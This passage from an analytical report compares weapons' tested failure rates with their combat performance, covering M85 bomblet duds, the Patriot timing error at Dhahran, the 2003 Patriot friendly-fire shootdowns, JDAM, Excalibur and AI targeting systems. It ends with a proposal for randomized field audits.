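In February 2007 IMI told an Australian Senate inquiry that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, and compared this with 20% to 40% for American bomblets. The American figures included every dud, while IMI's figure left out duds that had not armed. Norwegian researchers then put 93 unarmed M85 duds into cement mixers to imitate rough handling, and 18 exploded.

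Britain's defence ministry averaged the M85 bomblet's 2.3% failure rate in its tests with the 0.74% from acceptance tests and announced a rate of 1.9%. Switzerland said it had improved its own version, but King and colleagues thought small design changes would not affect most causes of failure. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported that IMI still claimed a failure rate of less than 1%, and that Israel was switching to the M85 because of the duds other bomblets had left in Lebanon.

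None of these replies included a competing field count. Norwegian People's Aid republished the study after Lithuania had left the cluster munitions treaty. Its accompanying *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) rejects the claim that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat.

### Dud rates from the 1991 Gulf War

The dud rates reported for American bomblets in the Gulf War come from tests. According to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), the US Army kept no data on duds in combat, so the auditors used the results of acceptance tests on samples from each production lot.

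Those tests implied failure rates of 2% to 3.3% for artillery shells and 2% to 23% for rockets. At 23%, a full launcher load of 12 rockets would leave 1,777 duds. The Army had cooled the rockets with the highest rate to −25°F (about −32°C) before firing them, and never repeated the test at desert temperatures. Some of the variation came from a design fault. After leaving the rocket, the bomblet spun in the direction that tightened its arming screw. The screw had not come loose in about half of the duds that testers examined.

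There is no figure for the failure rate in combat, but American bomblets killed at least 25 American service members, and the Army blamed 16 of those deaths on improper handling. Half of the rocket lots made from 1984 to 1989 had missed the Army's 5% goal, but nobody investigated until December 1989. The Army had expected to use the rockets to defend Europe against a Soviet attack, when its soldiers would not have had to cross the ground the rockets hit.

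Israel fired mostly these older American types in Lebanon, and the centre that coordinated clearance there thought 25% was a realistic overall dud rate. This rough estimate is far above the 2% to 3.3% found in the artillery tests.

### A hundred hours at Dhahran

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that finds aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. On 25 February 1991 a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

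GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the fault to how the computer calculated time. The computer counted tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, and the computer kept only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second on every tick. The software used the time to predict where the radar should look next for a missile.

| Hours since the last restart | Clock error | Error in where the radar looked |
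|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 seconds | 7 metres |
| 8 | 0.03 seconds | 55 metres |
| 20 | 0.07 seconds | 137 metres |
| 100 | 0.34 seconds | 687 metres |

After about 20 hours the radar was looking in the wrong place. The battery had been running for more than 100.

Engineers designed the Patriot on the wrong assumption that it would move often and run for only a few hours in each place. In Saudi Arabia it guarded fixed sites around the clock. Any number of two-hour tests would have found no fault, but every Scud that arrived after 20 hours of continuous running would still have got through.

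The Army had a warning on 11 February, when it received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The error grows steadily, so the shift would reach 50%, the point at which the system loses its target, after 20 hours, but nobody did that calculation. Officials thought the Israeli crews' long running times were unusual, but they corrected the software and told users that "very long run times" were a problem, without saying how long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Restarting the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have prevented the error from building up.

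The Israelis found the fault because they had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had recorders too, but did not use them because they feared the recorders would cause a shutdown. GAO later concluded that nobody could establish how often the Patriot had succeeded in that war.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The system had misidentified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

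A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defence, investigated. The full report is classified, and the public summary gives no tested misidentification rate, but it says that the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises before the war. In this case testing had revealed the problem, and the Pentagon had not acted on it.

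The summary also blames poor links between air-defence units, and largely automatic operation that suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Crews had learned to trust the software. The Army's own review found that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in tracking aircraft (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). The Register (2004) reported that Britain's defence ministry found the crew that shot down the Tornado was inexperienced and lacked equipment that could have helped to identify the aircraft.

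As with the invented munition, the rate of misidentification depends on what one divides by.

| Two misidentifications among | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 11 engagements | 18% | 2.3% to 52% |
| 41,000 coalition flights | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 170,000 to 1 in 5,700 |
| Millions of occasions when a Patriot unit could have observed a friendly aircraft | 2 in a million or less | Unknown, without an exact count |

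All three rows describe the same two events. There were about 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile, so a false-alarm rate of 1 in 20,500 flights was enough to make 18% of the engagements wrong.

The ranges are very wide because there were so few engagements. Two errors in 11 are compatible with an error rate anywhere from one in 40 to one in two. With 200 errors in 1,100 engagements, the same proportion, the range would be about 16% to 21%. Even these ranges overstate the precision of the data, because they treat the engagements as independent trials under constant conditions, and the conditions changed after the first shootdown.

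*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how a new safeguard led to the loss of an F/A-18. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s and had warned in 1992 against relying on its automatic mode. After a Patriot shot down a Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look at each target. Radar interference then created a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them. Because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired and destroyed the F/A-18. Nobody had tested the standby procedure for this kind of failure.

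In 2003, the Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The task force counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Even if all nine succeeded, that is little evidence of reliability, since a system with a true success rate of 72% would succeed in all nine about one time in 20.

### A bomb that matched its tests

The Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM) is probably the clearest example of a weapon that performed in war as it had in tests. It is a kit that uses satellite signals and motion sensors to steer an ordinary bomb to a set of coordinates. It was more than 95% reliable in over 450 test drops. American B-2 bombers then dropped about 650 in the 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, and a 2002 article in the *Acquisition Review Journal* put the kits' reliability in that campaign at 96%.

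The test and combat rates matched because the bomb only has to reach a point, not identify what is there, and satellite signals were as good over Serbia as over an American test range. On 7 May 1999 a B-2 dropped five of these bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. As with the ICRC warehouses in Afghanistan, the bombs hit where the crew had aimed them, but planners had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency.

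A weapon's hit rate can also fall quickly once an enemy adapts. Excalibur is an American artillery shell guided by satellite. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Congress in 2024 that it hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only about 6% of the time six weeks later, after Russian forces had learned to jam it. These figures are second-hand, but so large a fall is hard to explain by chance or careless counting.

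### Weapons and targeting systems with AI

Public data on weapons that resemble the munition are very weak. No army seems to have published a misidentification rate for any AI-enabled weapon in combat in 2025 or 2026 along with the number of engagements it was based on, and the figures that do exist measure something else.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that software that steers a Ukrainian drone through the last part of its flight raises its success rate from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These rates measure hits on targets that a human pilot has usually picked, so they do not show how often software would pick the wrong target.

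An older figure, closer to the classifier's task, comes from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time. Maven, the Pentagon's AI system for finding targets in images, did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Computer vision has improved since, so these figures are probably out of date, though the radar experiments showed a similar kind of drop. The rate of recognising tanks also does not measure how often the system mistakes a bus for a tank. The 90% accuracy reported for Lavender came from the Israeli army's own check, which nobody outside the army has been able to repeat.

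Incidents have drawn more attention than failure rates. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses a mistaken shootdown in 2026 in which nobody died. Witnesses told Congress at a September 2026 hearing that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled targeting under control, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The shootdown and the testimony are both reasons to investigate. But a failure rate cannot be calculated from a single incident without a count of the other engagements, and the incident may have had little to do with AI.

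*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an Americans for Responsible Innovation paper that calls for a legal minimum of human involvement, argues that autonomy is most useful in the conditions where current models are most fragile, such as when communications fail. The M85 and Patriot cases make this plausible, but only field data could show how large the effect is.

CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties for which American forces were responsible in Afghanistan (CNA 2018). In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. Like the friendly-fire figures from 1991, the CNA figure is a share of casualties, so it does not give the rate of human error per engagement.

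### What separates the cases

The size of the test campaign does not explain which weapons kept to their tested failure rates in war. Norway tested 9,408 bomblets and its estimate was wrong by a factor of ten, while a few hundred drops were enough for the JDAM. It mattered more whether the tests included the conditions that would cause failures in the field. For the JDAM in 1999, they mostly did. The Patriot's designers had not expected it to run for days, and the bomblets in the Norwegian trial rarely needed their self-destruct devices. FlightGlobal reports that the GAO found a similar problem in the 1991 air campaign, where many advanced weapons needed particular conditions that were not consistently present.

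This comparison uses only a handful of cases, and they are not a fair sample. Investigators study weapons that fail and rarely report on those that perform as their makers promised. The true share of tested rates that hold up could be much higher than these cases suggest.

To get better data, an army would have to record a weapon's tested failure rate as a prediction, along with the test conditions, before fielding it. It would then choose some of the weapon's uses at random and have someone outside the unit, preferably outside the army, find out what each one hit. The choice would need to be random because investigators can't learn the overall failure rate from complaints alone.

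The sample need not be large. Suppose the munition's misidentification rate is 1 in 1,000 engagements in tests and ten times higher in war. A random sample of 299 wartime engagements would then have a 95% chance of including at least one misidentification. If the rate in war were the same as in tests, the chance would still be 26%, so a single error would be a reason to examine more engagements but would not prove that the rate had risen.

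Ukraine is probably closest to being able to do this, since its drones film most of their strikes. Its ministry would have to draw the sample from all launches, including those for which no crew claimed points.
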